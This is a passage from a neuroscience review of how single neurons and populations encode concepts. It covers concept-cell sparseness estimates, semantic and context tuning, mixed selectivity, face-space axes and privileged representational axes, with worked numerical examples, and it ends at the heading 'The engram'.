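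### What a hundred pictures can miss

The third reason becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of the things a person knows, and a researcher shows *n* of those things, chosen at random. The chance that the cell stays silent throughout is

(1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If a person knows 10,000 things and the cell responds to 50 of them, *a* is 0.5%. When the person is shown 100 pictures, the cell has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of responding to none, about a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and about a 9% chance of responding to two or more. So more than three-quarters of such cells that respond at all will respond to only one picture. Each will look like a grandmother cell, although it would also respond to dozens of things the researcher never showed.

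A cell that responds to only one thing in 10,000 is much harder to find, because a set of 100 pictures will include that thing only 1% of the time. If every cell were like this, about 1% of them should respond during a session. Reber and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed patients 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, and 785 of 4,917 units (16%) responded to at least one. Most of the units were multi-units, and some familiar things may have more cells than others, so we should expect more than 1%, but 16% is still hard to explain if each cell responds to only one thing.

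Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked backwards from the responses to the fraction *a*. They began by treating every value of *a* as equally likely. On that assumption, if a cell responds to *r* out of *S* pictures, the average estimate of *a* is

(*r* + 1) / (*S* + 2).

After 100 pictures, this gives about 1% for a cell that never responded and about 2% for a cell that responded once. We can therefore learn very little from one cell, since 2% of 10,000 things is 200 things. Waydo and colleagues got a tighter estimate by combining the units they had recorded together in each session. From 1,425 units in 11 patients, they estimated that a neuron responds to 0.54% of things on average, or 1.2% if the threshold for a response is lowered to three standard deviations above rest.

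Waydo and colleagues assumed that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object and that the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons. If 0.54% of those neurons, or about 5 million, respond to each kind of object, then each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 kinds. This rules out one neuron per kind. It also counts against having many duplicate neurons that each respond to only one kind, unless the neurons do a different job from the one Waydo and colleagues assumed. If they signal that something is recent or familiar, they may track only a few hundred things at a time, and each could respond to just one or a few of those.

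The estimate could be too high or too low. An electrode in the hippocampus may have more than a hundred neurons within range, but researchers usually pick out only one to five, because most of the others stay silent. If those silent cells also represent things, the true fraction is lower. Using pictures of familiar things probably also raises the estimate. But some of the unresponsive units may not represent objects at all, and leaving out half of them raised the estimate to 0.9%.

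Waydo and colleagues also assumed that all neurons share the same fraction. With 42 units and 88 pictures, their model predicts that about 16 units will respond, but the average was about 8. They thought the model agreed well with the data overall, but this gap suggests that a few cells produced a large share of the responses.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found just that when they fitted models to later data from the same line of research. A single fraction for all cells fitted very badly. In the hippocampus, they got a good fit with two groups: 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of things, and the other 93% respond to only about 0.1%. (The fit was worse in other areas, particularly the parahippocampal cortex.)

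If a researcher recorded from 1,000 of these hippocampal cells while showing a person 100 pictures, about 65 of the 70 active cells would respond to at least one picture, and most of those would respond to two or more. About 89 of the 930 nearly silent cells would respond, almost always to only one picture. The active cells make up 7% of all the cells but would make up more than 40% of those the researcher reported, so the reported cells would not be representative of the whole population.

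This correction makes the hypothesis look better than Waydo's estimate did. If a person knows 10,000 things, an active cell responds to about 260 of them, but a nearly silent cell responds to only about 10. That is still more than one, but it is an average for a large group, so some cells in the group could respond to a single thing while others respond to twenty.

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, reached a very different estimate. They suspected that showing the same pictures repeatedly might make neurons more selective, so they had patients tell objects apart in a single, more natural viewing session. Across 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, the average neuron encoded 26% of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one,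 with similar figures for the amygdala.

Repetition is probably not the main reason for the difference, since Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that concept cells respond on the first trial of an experiment. The definition of a response may matter more. Suppose a neuron fires 2 spikes for most pictures, 3 for a quarter of them and 20 for one. With a high threshold, it counts as responding to one picture. A test sensitive to small differences would show that it carries information about a quarter of them. Magyar and Collins warn that measures which include these small differences can make a very selective neuron look unselective. But if other neurons use the small differences, the cell takes part in a distributed code, and a high threshold hides this.

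### Things that belong together

Estimates of how many things a neuron responds to don't show how those things are related. In *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Karkowski and colleagues (2025) analysed spikes as they arrived. When a picture made a neuron respond, their program chose others close to it in meaning to show next. This let them plot a tuning curve for meaning, as other researchers had done for the angle of a line. The responses of concept cells fell gradually as the pictures became less related to the one that produced the strongest response, and the fall was steepest in the hippocampus.

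Earlier experiments could easily have missed this. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (2023) points out that researchers had often used very varied pictures to find as many responsive units as possible. If a set contains only one insect, a cell that responds to any insect will look like a cell for that one. When the set included several members of each category, some units responded strongly to one member and more weakly to others.

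Graded responses are strong evidence against the claim that a concept cell fires for one thing only. Bowers's version allows for responses to similar things, so graded responses don't refute it, but they make it harder to test because researchers have to decide which point on a smooth curve the neuron codes for.

Sometimes the things that make a cell fire are connected only through a person's experience. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren, who appeared in a different *Rocky* film from Mr. T, but not for Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A cell for the characters of *Rocky* should have responded most to Stallone. They conclude that the response reflects a particular association in the patient's memory.

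Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, studied how neurons encode newly learned pairs of pictures, such as a person and a landmark. They found that cells in several regions came to encode the pair during the experiment, including 6 of the 10 visually responsive units in the hippocampus. If a cell can start responding to a second thing within one session, then whether it counts as a grandmother cell can also change.

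*A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on appearance. It reports on 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus and proposes that they have receptive fields in a space of visual features, so that a cell responds to any object whose features fall within a certain region of that space. Things that belong together often look alike, so the two explanations can be hard to tell apart.

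Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar account of cells that respond to faces. They object that the experiment behind it showed each picture only once and counted weak responses, so many of them could be false positives. The cells also took more than 400 milliseconds to respond, which seems too late for visual processing. A response to a written name is even stronger evidence against a visual explanation, because the words "Halle Berry" look nothing like the actress. But in Niediek's recordings, 228 of the 314 units that responded to just one picture did not respond to the written name, and a visual explanation could be right for many of them.

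### Stories, questions and episodes

A cell that stands for a person should respond to that person in any situation. But in rats and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether human neurons do the same by putting the same person into two different stories. In one, the narrator meets Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas. Nine patients learned four such stories and then retold them from memory 10 to 15 times.

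Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people (or, in five cases, places) than to the other. Only one of the 33 changed its response significantly with the story. While patients recalled the stories with no picture of the person on the screen, 16 of the 22 analysable units still distinguished the people, and none distinguished the stories. During learning, a decoder that used every unit in a session identified the person correctly 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, where chance was 50% for the story.

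The decoder had only about 35 units per session, so it could easily have missed a signal carried by a few rare cells. The team also used the same photograph of a person in both stories, though this can't explain the results during recall. For the cells the team found, the experiment supports the view that a neuron stands for one familiar thing regardless of context.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients while varying the task. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", followed by two pictures that the patient had to compare. Each session used five questions and four pictures, so the team could test whether a neuron's firing depended on the picture, the question or a particular combination of the two.

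The picture affected 597 neurons and the question affected 200, with 73 neurons in both groups. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired during every picture if the question had been "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations, like the one that fired for a train when the patient had to judge which image was brighter. (The 597 is inflated, because the team had chosen pictures that had already driven neurons that morning.)

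Fifty is small, but chance would have produced only about three. In the hippocampus and amygdala, about 1.7% of neurons responded to combinations. At that rate, Rey and colleagues should have found about a dozen, but they found only one, perhaps because a question changes what the patient has to do with a picture, while the stories changed only the setting. Different statistical tests may also have contributed.

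Both experiments suggest that the human brain mostly stores an event by activating separate cells for its parts. Bausch and colleagues found some evidence of how those parts might become linked. During and after the task, but not before it, neurons for pictures in the entorhinal cortex tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before neurons for questions in the hippocampus. This finding comes from just 40 pairs of neurons in six sessions, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the code is localist for people and objects but distributed for events, much as Plaut and McClelland's letter units were localist for letters and distributed for words.

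In contrast, *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from 30 people in which some neurons appeared to code a single remembered episode, either by how much they fired or by when. According to Kolibius and colleagues, these neurons responded to the whole combination of elements in the episode rather than to one element, such as a person. They found such neurons only in the hippocampus.

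These would be something like grandmother cells for events. They are hard to reconcile with the results of Rey and colleagues, who recorded from the hippocampus and found almost no cells tied to one story. Rey and colleagues point out that in one earlier report of cells for combinations, people learned in a single trial, so it is unclear how long such a code lasts. Their own patients heard each story many times. A cell might mark an event when it is new and contribute less once the person knows the story well, but neither experiment tested this.

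Episode cells would also complicate the older results. Magyar and Collins note that a neuron that fires for a picture of someone may represent a remembered event involving that person. A patient who once saw Jennifer Aniston at an airport could have a cell for that day, and testing it with a hundred photographs of Aniston would not distinguish it from a cell that represents her.

### Remembering someone and recognising them

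Concept cells seem to have more to do with memory than with sight. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that these cells begin to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. Niediek and colleagues had patients learn a story made from pictures that made their neurons fire, then recall its contents in order. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their own picture came up in the recall than before the others, while the patient was still trying to remember what came next.

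Evidence from patients with damage to the region supports the same conclusion. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He lost the ability to form new memories of events, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that he performed much like other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote in 2005 that people who lose parts of this region on both sides can generally still perceive images normally.

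This seriously undermines the view that people use these cells to recognise their grandmothers. It doesn't rule out grandmother cells elsewhere in the brain, where surgeons have placed fewer fine wires. It also leaves open whether remembering an afternoon with your grandmother depends on the cells that respond to her, because none of these experiments silenced a person's concept cells.

### A whole film

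Isolated photographs are not much like ordinary life. In another experiment, published in 2025, 29 patients watched the full 83-minute romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer* while researchers recorded from 2,286 neurons. The researchers marked the frames in which each main character appeared and looked for neurons that changed their firing when a character came on screen.

Only 46 neurons responded to the character Summer, and most of their responses were too unreliable to predict when she was in the frame. A program that used the whole population of neurons predicted this better than chance, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Summer is in about half the frames, so this score means the program was right about 65% of the time.

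The low number of responsive cells is consistent with a sparse code. By Waydo's estimate of 0.54%, only about 12 of the 2,286 neurons should respond to any one character. The program also did about as well after the researchers excluded all the neurons that responded to Summer, so the remaining neurons carried information about her. This result is harder to reconcile with the grandmother cell hypothesis and supports a distributed code for the characters. However, many patients may have first encountered Summer that day, and Bowers limits the hypothesis to familiar people.

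The program may also have used activity related to something other than Summer. It scored 0.99 when the researchers split the frames at random between training and testing, but neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, so the program could match a test frame to its neighbours in the training set. The score fell to 0.31 when they left at least 32 seconds between training and test frames. This gap prevents such matching, but if Summer often appears in the same rooms, activity related to the rooms could still help predict when she is on screen.

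## Codes spread over many neurons

In the experiment with the film, few neurons responded to Summer, yet a program could use the other neurons' activity to detect, with some accuracy, when she was on screen. To compare codes like these, researchers need to measure how widely the activity for each thing spreads over a population of neurons, and work out the advantages and disadvantages of a wider spread.

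In a *local* code, one neuron fires for each thing; in a *sparse* code, a small fraction of the population fires; and in a *dense* code, a large share does. In a population of 100 neurons, that would be 1 neuron for a local code, perhaps 5 for a sparse code and perhaps 50 for a dense code. There are no agreed boundaries between them. Sparse and dense codes are both distributed in the sense Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart used in 1986. As Plaut and McClelland quote them, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each thing, and each element helps represent many things. Concept cells are the usual example of a sparse code in people.

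### Measuring sparseness

Counting active neurons would be easy if they were either on or off, but firing rates are graded. Treves and Rolls introduced a standard measure that avoids choosing a threshold. For *n* neurons with firing rates *r*₁ to *r*ₙ,

*a* = (Σ*r*ᵢ / *n*)² / (Σ*r*ᵢ² / *n*),

which is the square of the average rate divided by the average of the squared rates. If *k* neurons fire equally and the rest are silent, *a* is simply *k*/*n*, the fraction active. A lower value means a sparser code. (Some researchers use a rescaled version, (1 − *a*) / (1 − 1/*n*), which runs the other way, from 0 for the densest code to 1 for the sparsest.)

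Suppose a picture makes one neuron fire 20 times a second, another 10 times a second, and eight others twice a second. The average rate is 4.6 and the average squared rate is 53.2, so *a* is 4.6²/53.2, or about 0.40. But if every neuron's resting rate is two spikes a second, a researcher might subtract it first. The two highest rates then become 18 and 8, the rest become zero, and *a* falls to about 0.17. Two laboratories could therefore report different sparseness for the same recording.

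The formula can also measure how selective a single neuron is, using its responses to many stimuli. The two results can differ. If one neuron out of 100 fires equally for every picture and the others never fire, the population's response to each picture is as sparse as possible, but the active neuron isn't selective at all.

### What the larger number costs

A hundred neurons can name only 100 things if one neuron fires for each. If any five can fire together, the number of possible patterns is

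100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

With 50 active at a time, there are about 10²⁹.

These numbers assume that only one thing is present. Suppose two things appear together and their patterns share no neurons, so that ten neurons fire. If every pattern of five stands for something, the ten active neurons contain 252 such patterns, and 126 different pairs of things would produce the same activity, so an observer could not tell which pair was present. A local code doesn't have this problem, because 100 neurons that each stand for one thing can signal any combination of the 100 things.

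A brain could avoid most of the confusion by leaving most patterns unused. If it used 10,000 of the 75 million patterns, chosen at random, the ten neurons active for two things would contain the full pattern of some absent thing only about 3% of the time. But with five things and 25 active neurons, about seven absent things would seem to be present. A dense code does much worse. If 50 neurons fire for each thing, five things activate about 97 of the 100 neurons, and roughly 1,200 of the 10,000 things would seem to be present. Graded firing rates would help to separate the patterns, and so would attending to one thing at a time, but a code that can represent very many things can't represent many of them at once.

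Patterns that share neurons can also interfere with each other during learning. Plaut and McClelland describe how computer models resolve this trade-off when the number of units to use isn't set in advance. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs tend to produce denser activity, because overlap lets the model apply what it has learned to new cases. Recognising words and faces tends to produce sparser activity, because similar inputs there need different outputs. On this view, we shouldn't expect activity to be equally sparse throughout the brain.

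### Combining broadly tuned cells

Overlap can also make a code more precise. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called one version of this idea *coarse coding*. In a simple example, 100 cells have receptive fields scattered evenly over a screen ten centimetres square, and a dot moves across the screen in a straight line. If each field is a square one centimetre wide, the dot enters and leaves about 10 fields, so the set of active cells changes about 20 times, or once every half centimetre. If each field is four centimetres wide, the dot passes through about 40 fields and the set changes about 80 times, or once every 1.25 millimetres. The wider fields let the population locate the dot more precisely, even though each cell locates it less precisely.

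In general, the number of changes grows in proportion to

*n* × *r*^(*k* − 1),

where *n* is the number of cells, *r* is the width of their fields, and *k* is the number of properties that the cells measure. Widening the fields makes no difference for one property, and it helps more as the number of properties grows. This calculation ignores noise and assumes sharp-edged fields. The price is again paid when several things are present, since two dots that are closer together than the width of a field will activate many of the same cells.

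In the best-known experimental example, published in 1986, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner recorded from more than 200 cells in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching towards targets in eight directions. Each cell fired most for one direction but also fired for many others. To predict where the arm would go, the researchers treated each cell as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction. They made the arrow longer the more the cell's firing rose above its average, and reversed it if the firing fell below. The sum of the arrows, called the *population vector*, pointed close to the direction of the reach.

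Suppose four cells prefer movements at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a flat surface. Each fires 20 spikes a second on average, plus 15 times the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction. For a movement at 30°, the changes from average are about +13, +7.5, −13 and −7.5. Each change sets the length of an arrow along that cell's preferred direction, and a negative change flips the arrow. The arrows add up to 26 along the 0° line and 15 along the 90° line, so their sum points to 30°, even though no cell prefers that direction.

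If noise lowers the first cell's response by 6 spikes, the sum becomes 20 and 15, and the estimate moves to 37°. With hundreds of cells, such errors largely average out. Errors from an uneven spread of preferred directions are harder to remove. If we add a second cell that prefers 0°, the sum becomes 39 and 15, and the vector points to 21° even without noise.

The population vector is a decoder that researchers apply, so its success doesn't show that the spinal cord sums vectors or that the cells represent direction. Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out in 1988 that cells concerned with changes in muscle length could show the same broad tuning, and their population vector would also tend to point along the movement. Hu and colleagues count the 1986 result among those that shifted researchers' attention from the tuning of single neurons to the information many cells carry together.

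### Learning a sparse code from photographs

Olshausen and Field asked in 1996 whether sparseness could explain why simple cells in V1 prefer short, oriented stripes. They looked for a set of small patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs, with as few patterns as possible in use at a time. If φᵢ is a pattern and *a*ᵢ is how strongly a patch uses it, the quantity to minimise is

*E* = Σ (patch − Σ*a*ᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ).

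The first part sums the squared errors over all the pixels in the patch. The second part penalizes activity, with weight λ. *S* can be the absolute value of *a*ᵢ or another function that penalizes a few strong activities less than many moderate ones.

Suppose a patch has two pixels, both of brightness 3, and three patterns of equal length are available: the left pixel alone (1, 0), the right pixel alone (0, 1), and both pixels together (0.71, 0.71). The first two patterns together rebuild the patch exactly, each with a strength of 3, for a penalty of 6λ. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of about 4.2, for a lower penalty of about 4.2λ. If only one pixel were bright, the pattern for that pixel alone would have the lowest penalty. The most useful patterns therefore depend on which pixel values tend to occur together in photographs.

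The program started with random patterns. For each batch of patches, it found the strengths that minimised *E*, then changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeated this many times. It produced 192 patterns of 16 by 16 pixels. Most were short, oriented stripes confined to a small part of the patch, much like Gabor functions and the receptive fields of simple cells. Rebuilding the patches accurately was not enough to produce these stripes, since the standard method for rebuilding patches from a limited number of patterns, which has no penalty on activity, gives patterns that extend over the whole patch.

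This was an impressive result, because nobody had told the program about edges or about cats. It shows that fields like those in V1 are a good way to describe natural scenes sparsely. It is weaker evidence that V1 has them for that reason, since other goals lead to similar fields. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that Gabor-like tuning also appears in the early layers of artificial networks trained for other visual tasks. (Researchers later adapted the idea of a sparse code, in the form of sparse autoencoders, to search for features inside artificial networks.)

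### Cells that respond to combinations

The codes described so far represent the identity of things or their properties. An animal also has to decide what to do, and some of those decisions depend heavily on how cells combine information.

Suppose a monkey sees a red or green light and hears a high or low tone. The monkey should press a lever if the light is red or the tone is high, but not both. Logicians call this rule *exclusive-or*. One neuron fires only for the red light and another only for the high tone. A third neuron multiplies each response by a weight, adds the results and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold *t*.

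No choice of weights works. The monkey should press for red alone and for high alone, so each weight must exceed *t*. It should not press for green and low, when both cells are silent and the total is zero, so *t* can't be negative. The sum of the two weights must then also exceed *t*, so the monkey will wrongly press when the light is red and the tone is high.

The problem disappears if a further cell fires only for the combination of red and high. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the totals come out right:

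| Light and tone | Red cell | High cell | Combination cell | Total | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Red, low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Green, high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Red, high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to divide these four situations into "press" and "don't press". A reader of this kind can carry out 14 of them with the two pure cells alone, and all 16 with the combination cell added.

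A cell that responds to several variables has *mixed selectivity*. The mixing helps only if it is *nonlinear*, meaning that the response to the combination differs from the sum of the responses to the parts. A cell that just adds its responses to red and to high wouldn't help, because the reading neuron can already add. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, reports that experiments have found only marginal linear mixing.

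Rigotti and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in 2013. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons in two monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects in order. In some blocks of trials, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others, it was shown three objects and had to look at the two it had seen, in the same order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

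Many neurons responded to odd combinations. One fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only if object C had come first. Such a neuron is hard to label, and physiologists had often set cells like it aside.

The team then tested whether information about the task survived when no neuron's average response differed between the two tasks. They added noise to each neuron's responses to equalize its averages, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify which task the monkey was doing. Its accuracy began at chance and rose as the monkey had more to remember. For example, suppose a neuron fires when C comes first in the recognition task or D comes first in the recall task. Its average is the same in both tasks, but a decoder can identify the task by combining its firing with that of other neurons that indicate which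 object came first.

Rigotti and colleagues also estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) two-way groupings of the 24 conditions a simple reading neuron could carry out. They expressed the answer as a number of *dimensions*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the population's activity varies between conditions. During the delay after the second object, the estimate approached the maximum of 24, compared with fewer than 8 for simulated neurons that had similar noise but each responded to one variable. The team had recorded many of the real neurons at different times, and they constructed more neurons for the analysis by swapping the object labels on real responses.

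The number of dimensions fell when monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, though a decoder could identify the two objects just as well on those trials. The monkeys seemed to remember the objects but fail to combine them properly with the rest of the task. The difference between correct and mistaken trials vanished when the team removed the nonlinear part of the responses, but not when they removed the linear part. This ties mixed selectivity to behaviour more closely than decoding alone does, but it is still a correlation, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the change in activity.

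*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) comes closer to a causal test. Mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide whether to turn left or right, which is an exclusive-or problem. The researchers silenced areas of cortex with light and found that performance depended on a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas, particularly when the mice had to combine the two cues. Within that network, some neurons responded to just one type of trial, and a relatively small number of cells were enough to represent the direction of the reward accurately. The silencing affected whole areas, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of neurons with mixed selectivity.

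Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) conclude from such work that a mixed-selectivity neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself" and that only other neurons can disambiguate its activity. This fits the prefrontal cell that fired for A or D after C, but not every nonlinear cell. The combination cell in the lever example means "red and high", and a mouse neuron that fires in one type of trial is easy to describe. Rigotti and colleagues would also have found 24 dimensions if each of the 24 conditions had its own cell, but they rejected that explanation because too many of their neurons were active in each condition. So nonlinear mixing explains how a simple reader can solve hard problems, but it doesn't imply that the cells are uninterpretable.

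*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixed codes also protect information from noise, whether or not the readout is linear, and offers recordings from monkey parietal cortex as evidence. If so, mixed cells should be common even where no task requires combining the variables.

Neurons that respond to several variables do seem to be common. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (2026), Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Neurons in primary sensory areas were specialised, but most neurons elsewhere responded to several variables in diverse ways and rarely duplicated one another. The researchers could still often tell from a neuron's responses which region it came from. All the mice did the same kind of task,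 which makes regions easier to compare, but a neuron might look more or less specialised in a different task.

### Face cells that measure

Face cells show another way that single neurons can contribute to a distributed code. On what Cao (2025) calls the *feature-based* view, each cell responds to many faces that share a visual property, and recognising a person takes many cells.

*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) proposed an exact version of this view. It represented each face as a point in a 50-dimensional space, with half of the dimensions describing the face's shape and half its appearance, such as skin tone and texture (The Scientist, *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*). The team recorded from 205 neurons while two macaques viewed 2,000 faces (Fierce Electronics, *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*).

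Chang and Tsao found that a face cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position along a single axis through this space, which can be a mixture of many of the 50 dimensions. The formula is

*r* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*₅₀*f*₅₀ + *c*₀,

where the *f*s are the face's coordinates, the *c*s are the cell's weights and *c*₀ is a constant. It is the linear filter from the study of receptive fields, applied to measurements of a face rather than to points of light.

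If a cell has a constant of 20 and weights of 3 and 4 on just two dimensions, a face at (2, 1) produces 20 + 6 + 4 = 30 spikes. A face at (−2, 4) also produces 20 − 6 + 16 = 30, though the two may look quite different. The cell's response doesn't distinguish them, but the response of a second cell with a different axis probably would. Without noise, 50 cells with suitably different axes would determine all 50 coordinates. Chang and Tsao tested this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but lay at the same position along a cell's axis, and the cell responded identically to them. They could also use the activity of the whole group to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen.

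Bowers rejected Chang and Tsao's conclusion about grandmother cells because the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title as the paper, wrote that researchers had long explained face recognition by populations of cells, so the idea of a neuron for each face was a straw man. They also wrote that Chang and Tsao had not worked out the code. According to Bowers, they doubted the 50-dimensional face space too, because a decoder can extract information about faces from cells that the animal doesn't use to recognize them.

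*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) examined responses in three face patches to unfamiliar faces and to faces the monkeys knew well. The cells' responses still varied widely across familiar faces. In two of the patches, the axis that described a cell's responses to familiar faces diverged from its axis for unfamiliar ones shortly after the face appeared. Knowing a face seems to change the distributed code in these patches rather than replace it with one cell per face. This answers part of Bowers's objection, but dedicated cells could still exist elsewhere or be too rare to turn up in the recordings.

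The dispute also depends on what a localist code is supposed to represent. If a cell obeys the formula, an observer can determine the face's position along that cell's axis from that cell alone, but nothing more. By Plaut and McClelland's reasoning, the code is localist with respect to axes and distributed with respect to people. Chang and Tsao's results are strong evidence against a localist code for unfamiliar people in these patches, but very little evidence against the idea that single neurons have describable functions.

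More recent work from Tsao's laboratory has made it harder to say what each cell measures. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects while recording from two face patches. They used an artificial network trained to recognise objects to describe each picture as a point in a 60-dimensional space. For each cell, they then worked out one axis in this space from its responses to faces and another from its responses to the other objects. If a cell always measures the same thing, the two axes should match, but they were almost unrelated. The axes from objects pointed consistently towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the axes from faces pointed in many directions.

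Timing explained this. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's axis for faces resembled its axis for objects. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the code changed across the population. In one patch, 62% of cells reversed their preference along the main dimensions of the space. Responses became sparser, and the cells began to distinguish finer details of faces. These changes didn't happen for other objects. Shi and colleagues think the cells first help detect a face and then help identify it.

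A cell's axis therefore depends on what is on the screen and how long it has been there. A single tuning curve or an average over the whole response would hide the change. Any brain area that uses these cells to identify a face would also have to account for the switch, perhaps by relying on the later spikes.

Axes may also be useful for describing cells outside the face patches. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reports that V4 cells whose responses are not sparse respond to natural images in a graded, roughly linear way. Each cell's responses range from the images that excite it least to those that excite it most, so a preferred stimulus describes only one end of that range.

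### Whether single neurons are a special choice

If what matters is the pattern of activity over a population, single neurons may be no more useful to study than any other combination of neurons. For example, if two cells fire at rates *x* and *y*, replacing these with (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2 rotates the axes of a graph by 45°. The new pair contains the same information, and the responses to any two stimuli are as far apart as before. A decoder that adds up weighted inputs can do just as well with either pair once its weights are adjusted. Many standard methods for comparing brains depend only on these distances, so their results would be the same if every neuron's tuning were replaced by such a mixture.

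Neurons would still be physically special because they emit spikes, but their individual tuning might not be special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of artificial networks, calls a set of axes *privileged* if something favors features lining up with them, and adds that features often don't line up even then.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, and de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Researchers take two systems that have received the same stimuli, such as two brains. They match each unit in one system to the unit in the other whose responses correlate with it best, then measure the correlation on stimuli not used for the matching. Next they rotate the axes of one system at random,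 which preserves all the distances, and repeat the comparison. If single units are an arbitrary choice of axes, the rotation should make no difference.

For example, suppose that two animals each have one cell that tracks an object's width and another that tracks its height, and that width and height vary independently and by the same amount. Each cell then has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other animal. Rotating one animal's axes by 45° lowers the best correlation to about 0.71. If each animal's cells instead mixed width and height independently at random, a further rotation would not change the best correlation on average.

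In several kinds of recordings from different brain systems, Khosla and colleagues found that the axes were consistent between individuals, and also between brains and artificial networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. De Varda and colleagues report that the real axes of human sensory areas come fairly close to the best match that any rotation could achieve. This is good evidence that evolution, learning or both push different brains towards similar tuning, not merely towards similar distances between stimuli.

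Some of this evidence comes from brain scans, in which each unit is a *voxel*, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. Consistent voxels show that similar neurons cluster in similar ways in different people, but not that every neuron in a voxel has the same tuning. The scans therefore support privileged patches of cortex more directly than privileged cells.

A privileged axis can also have more than one meaning. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the units would. Mixed selectivity is therefore compatible with privileged axes, unless the mixing is random. They suggest that brain areas may form a gradient, with strongly privileged axes in sensory cortex and more mixing in areas that process language. The results from mice look similar, with specialized neurons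 in primary sensory areas and less specialized ones elsewhere, though they come from a different species and a different kind of measurement.

Researchers are still working out why some axes are privileged. *Contravariance Theory* argues that the demands of a task can be enough to produce them. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) tests whether nonlinear responses help to single out particular axes. One nonlinearity in neurons is that they can't fire fewer than zero spikes. In the example of the two cells, *x* − *y* is negative whenever the second fires more than the first, so a neuron would need a high resting rate, or a partner for the negative values, to represent that rotated axis. Khosla and colleagues add that, compared with a rotated code that could contain the same information, the axes brains actually use keep fewer neurons active, need less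 wiring to the next stage and improve generalisation under realistic biological limits.

Consistency between individuals doesn't guarantee that a particular cell keeps its tuning. In some brain areas, the cells that respond to a familiar place or task change over weeks, even though the animal's behaviour stays much the same.

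## The engram

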